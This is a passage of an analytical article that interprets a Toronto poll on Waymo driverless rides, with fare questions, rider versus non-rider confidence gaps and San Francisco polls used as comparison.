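More Torontonians want driverless rides (41%) than want to keep testing with a driver in the car (35%). The 41% combines the 30% who would try driverless rides in selected areas with the 11% who want an ongoing service. Most Torontonians still oppose paid driverless rides, so both supporters and opponents of Waymo could accurately cite the results in their favour.

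The supporter's headline leaves out the 18% who would end testing altogether. With them included, 53% want no public driverless rides as the next step. The six-point lead is also fragile. When two shares *p* and *q* come from the same *n* people, the margin of error on the gap between them is

1.96 × √[(*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²) / *n*]

For 41% and 35% of 1,000 people, that is about 5.4 points, and weighting usually makes it somewhat larger.

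The opponent's headline leaves out some residents' willingness to experiment. A trial or a service was the choice of 41% of respondents, but only 36% supported paid driverless rides, so at least 5% were open to driverless rides without supporting paid ones. They might accept a small or free trial. Many of Waymo's supporters are also cautious. At least 25% of respondents would allow paid driverless rides but did not choose an ongoing service as the next step. That is about seven in ten of those who would allow paid rides. David Valentin, Liaison's principal, concluded that "there's room for a trial".

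The 35% who want to keep testing with a driver may still accept a 2028 launch, because Waymo plans to do supervised testing next. Some may want a driver in the car permanently and others only until the company has proved itself, but Liaison's four options don't distinguish between these views.

The results are mixed for the campaigners. A pause on driverless rides while testing continues would suit a small majority of residents, but only the 18% who would end testing agree with "Say No to Waymo" in its literal sense.

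### What the fare questions can predict

Cutting Waymo's fare from $20 to $15 led 12% of respondents to switch to it, or about one in six of those who had chosen a driver at equal prices. If each further dollar had the same effect, Waymo would have to charge about $8 to be chosen as often as a $20 ride with a driver. This is only an illustration, because people who still refused Waymo at $15 are probably harder to persuade than those who switched.

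Americans gave similar answers in the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a consumer survey. According to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*, 56% preferred a taxi with a driver and 12% a robotaxi. When the robotaxi was cheaper, again by $5 according to CoMotion's *Robotaxis’ public opinion problem*, the figures were 48% and 19%. Even if assured that the cars were completely safe, 42% would refuse to ride, so better crash statistics alone may not persuade them.

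Hypothetical questions like these are much more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting how many rides Waymo would sell. The same people answered twice and only the fare changed, so the 12-point shift is reasonable evidence that price matters. But almost none of the respondents can have used the service regularly, and those who chose a driver in the phone poll didn't have to pay for one. The poll also gives someone who never takes taxis the same weight as someone who takes one every night.

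The questions also leave out reasons other than price for choosing a robotaxi. In the University of Southern California's LABarometer survey (2026), 21% of women in Los Angeles County considered driverless ride-hailing safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for Uber and Lyft. Among men, the shares were almost equal. Women travelling alone late at night may therefore choose differently from how they answered the phone survey.

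Waymo's American customers take about 500,000 rides a week even though Waymo costs more than Uber or Lyft, which is not what the polls would suggest. Liaison did not ask about a Waymo that costs more than the alternative, although that may be the case in Toronto at first.

Waymo could fill its cars even though most Toronto residents would rather have a driver, because a robotaxi company needs only a minority of residents as customers. In the Los Angeles survey, 5% of residents had used a driverless service in the past year and 28% had used Uber or Lyft. Toronto's ride-hailing companies provided about 238,000 trips a day in 2025. If Waymo won only the 15% who would choose it at equal prices, and they rode as often as everyone else, it would have about 36,000 trips a day. With 500 cars making 18 trips a day each, it could provide a quarter of those trips.

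### Riders and non-riders

People who have taken a robotaxi like them far more than people who haven't. The market-research firm J.D. Power (2024) found that 76% of Americans who had ridden in one were confident in fully automated cars, compared with 20% of those who hadn't. At equal fares, 77% of riders would choose a robotaxi over a car with a driver, according to J.D. Power's *Robotaxis vs. Rideshare Vehicles*, five times the share in Toronto.

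People who already like the idea of driverless taxis are the most likely to try one. This self-selection could produce a large gap in support between people who have ridden in one and people who haven't, even if no ride changed anyone's mind. The gap is therefore not enough to conclude that Torontonians will support driverless taxis once they have tried one.

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of those who had not (Bishop 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). This gap could arise without riding changing anyone's mind, if people who were already comfortable were more likely to ride. Out of every 1,000 adults, about 70 were comfortable and about 50 had ridden, including 20 of the comfortable ones. The same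 figures would result if all 70 had been comfortable from the start and 20 of them had taken a ride, along with 30 people who were not comfortable.

There is some direct evidence that rides change minds. In an earlier study, J.D. Power (2023) found that 47% of riders gained trust during a ride. However, it described these riders as "new-tech adopters", who may be easier to impress than Torontonians who strongly oppose the service.

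People who live near robotaxis but have never taken one are a better test of how exposure affects confidence, because they didn't choose to be exposed. In J.D. Power's 2024 study, 34% of them were confident in the technology, compared with 20% of non-riders nationally. The effect of living near the cars could be larger, because the keenest residents had probably already taken a ride and so weren't counted in this group. According to Smart Cities Dive, the study had only 733 respondents in the five robotaxi cities, including riders.

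The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report found a similar difference in a survey of more than 3,000 Americans. In areas with Waymo, 52% thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere, according to Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis, But Only When They Show Up*. In those areas, 30% of parents would let their children ride, compared with 12% elsewhere. But Waymo chose where to launch, and residents of Phoenix and San Francisco may have been more open to the technology before it arrived, so comparing places cannot show whether Waymo's presence changed people's opinions.

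### San Francisco before and after

The strongest evidence comes from polls that asked San Francisco voters the same question at different times. The local political group GrowSF commissioned the polls, which asked whether to allow driverless vehicles to provide passenger service. According to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), support rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, while strong opposition fell from 35% to 16%.

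| City and date | Support | Oppose | In favour, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, September 2023 | 44% | 51% | 46% |
| San Francisco, July 2025 | 67% | 29% | 70% |
| London, June 2026 | 29% | 42% | 41% |
| Toronto, November 2026 | 36% | 51% | 41% |

The questions differed between polls, and the San Francisco polls covered only voters, so small differences between cities mean little. Still, public opinion in Toronto and London is now close to what it was in San Francisco in 2023.

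San Francisco's shift cannot be explained by robotaxi riders already being more favourable, because the polls included both riders and non-riders. GrowSF interviewed different people each time, so the polls didn't track which voters changed their minds, but a 23-point rise in under two years is too large to come mainly from new voters replacing old ones.

GrowSF supports robotaxis, and its *Waymo robotaxis are safer than human drivers* (2025) urged the city to keep expanding access to them. But a sample skewed towards supporters would have raised support in both polls, so GrowSF's views are more a reason to doubt the 67% than to doubt the size of the increase.

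The September 2023 starting point is a bigger problem, because opinion may have been unusually low then. Robotaxis were already carrying passengers, and the fire department had spent that summer complaining about them. Part of the later rise may have come from Cruise's departure rather than from Waymo's performance. A general American trend is a less likely explanation. YouGov (2025) found 26% of adults nationally very or somewhat enthusiastic about driverless cars in March 2025, and another YouGov poll found 25% that September. The first poll came near the end of the San Francisco period and the second came after it, so they can't rule out an earlier national rise, but enthusiasm across the country was still low.

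The 67% figure also makes San Franciscans' support look more wholehearted than it is. In a 2026 *San Francisco Chronicle* poll of 1,077 voters that offered "mixed emotions" as an answer, 39% chose it, 42% considered self-driving cars a good thing and 18% reacted negatively, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. Among self-described progressives, critics outnumbered supporters by 30% to 25%, despite years of familiarity with the cars.

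Survey results from Los Angeles suggest that familiarity with driverless cars may not settle doubts about their safety. Only 9% of county residents in the LABarometer survey rated the cars as safe from accidents, the lowest figure for any form of transport, although Waymo's crash record there is much better than that of human drivers. Uber and Lyft scored 12%, but the difference could be due to chance. Most respondents had never taken a Waymo, and many live outside its service area.

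Batur and Pendyala (2026) found that 22% of American adults would be comfortable walking or cycling near an automated vehicle, slightly fewer than the 25% who would be comfortable riding alone in one. Pedestrians and cyclists have to share the street with Waymo's cars even if they never ride in one, so the company could gain loyal customers in Toronto without reassuring the 45% who expect more dangerous streets. Something similar may be happening in the United States, since YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Americans' impression of the company worsened in 2026 while more of them considered using it.

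Liaison polled Toronto residents before any driverless rides began, which gives the city a better baseline for tracking opinion than San Francisco had. Polling the same people again, and asking each time whether they had taken a ride, would show how much riders' views had changed and whether they were already keen beforehand. Until the specialists leave the cars, though, residents will be getting used to a Waymo with a person at the wheel, which most of them already accept. Ontario must decide by October 2027 whether to extend its pilot, and may well have to do so before residents have any experience of the driverless service that half of them oppose.
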